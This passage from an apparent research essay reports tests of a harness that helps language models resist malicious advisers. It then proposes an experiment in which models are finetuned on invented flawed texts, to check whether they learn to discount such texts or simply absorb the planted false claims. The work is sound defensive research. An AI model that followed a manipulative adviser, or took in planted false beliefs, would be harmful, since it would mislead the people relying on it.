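|---|---|---|
| No harness | 41% | 98% |
| τ = 0.2 (always follows the adviser) | 0% | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 (follows if *v* is positive) | 55% | 100% |
| τ = the model's success rate | 63% | 83% |
| τ = 0.8 (never follows the adviser) | 67% | 68% |

At τ = 0.5, the harness did better than the bare model on the software tasks when the advice was malicious, and no worse when it was honest. On the online listings, success rose from 22% to 58% with malicious advice and from 92% to 93% with honest advice. This looks like a gain in discernment, but it did not extend to the websites, where success with honest advice fell from 83% to 33%, apparently because the models rated even the right links close to zero. The tests covered only ten software tasks, ten sets of listings and four website tasks, and picking the best τ after seeing the results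 makes the method look better than it is.

The harness calls the model several times for every decision, which is slow and expensive. A developer could instead finetune a model on the harness's decisions, so that it learns to rate a recommendation before being influenced by the adviser's argument. It is not known whether the model would still do this in tasks unlike those in the training data.

### A test of real learning

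No one has tested these methods on texts like the bixonimania preprints. A model could also pass every test above by learning something narrower than vigilance, such as obeying labels or expecting three out of four peers to be wrong. A convincing test would start with several hundred invented claims that no model could have seen. For each claim, the researchers would write a sound text and copies that each differ from it by a single cue of one of the four kinds. They would also write a copy with something that resembles the cue but gives no reason for doubt.

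| Kind of cue | Flawed copy | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | "We made up these patients" | "We made up names for these patients", to protect their privacy |
| Impossible affiliation | A university in a city that doesn't exist | A real university with an odd name |
| Category error | A psychiatric suffix on an eye disease | A rare but correct medical term |
| Internal impossibility | Fifty patients in the abstract, a hundred in the table | Fifty patients in the abstract, a hundred eyes in the table |

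All the copies should be the same length, and the cue should appear sometimes in the abstract and sometimes near the end. Otherwise a model could pass by reacting to the cue's position, or fail because it didn't read far enough.

The reward has to teach discounting and not inversion. Because the claims are invented, the researchers can decide which are true. In sound texts and look-alikes, most claims should be true. In flawed texts, a claim should be true exactly as often as it would be if nobody had made it. The model states a probability *p*, and its penalty is (*p* − 1)² if the claim is true and *p*² if it is false. If such claims are true with frequency *q*, the average penalty is

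*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*, the belief of someone who had never seen the text. Many of the claims should be toss-ups beforehand. If *q* is 0.5, a model that inverts and answers 0.1 pays an extra 0.16. If *q* is 0.1, a model that answers 0.01 pays an extra 0.008, which would hardly discourage it.

Training would then use three of the four kinds of cue, and the researchers would repeat the experiment, omitting a different kind each time. If *d′* rose only for the kinds used in training, the model would have learned just those cues, whereas a rise for the omitted kind would be evidence of something more general. The flawed texts should make up a small minority of the training data in some versions and half in others, to show how far their proportion alone shifts the criterion.

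The look-alikes guard against blanket doubt, but measuring how often a model accepts them takes more data than these studies have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 90% to 85%, researchers would need about 700 look-alikes for each version of the model. The science test above had 40 questions, so each question changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

Finally, the test should cover what models absorb from texts during finetuning as well as how they handle texts they are reading, since Slocum and colleagues' Llama model absorbed claims from documents that it could recognise as false. The researchers would have two models, one with the judgement training and one without, answer questions with the texts in view. They would then finetune fresh copies of both on the same texts and ask the same questions without the texts. Some claims should appear in one text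 and others in thousands, since repetition may overwhelm what the model has learned about sources. The finetuned copies must also absorb the claims in the sound texts, because otherwise a model that learned nothing from finetuning would pass.
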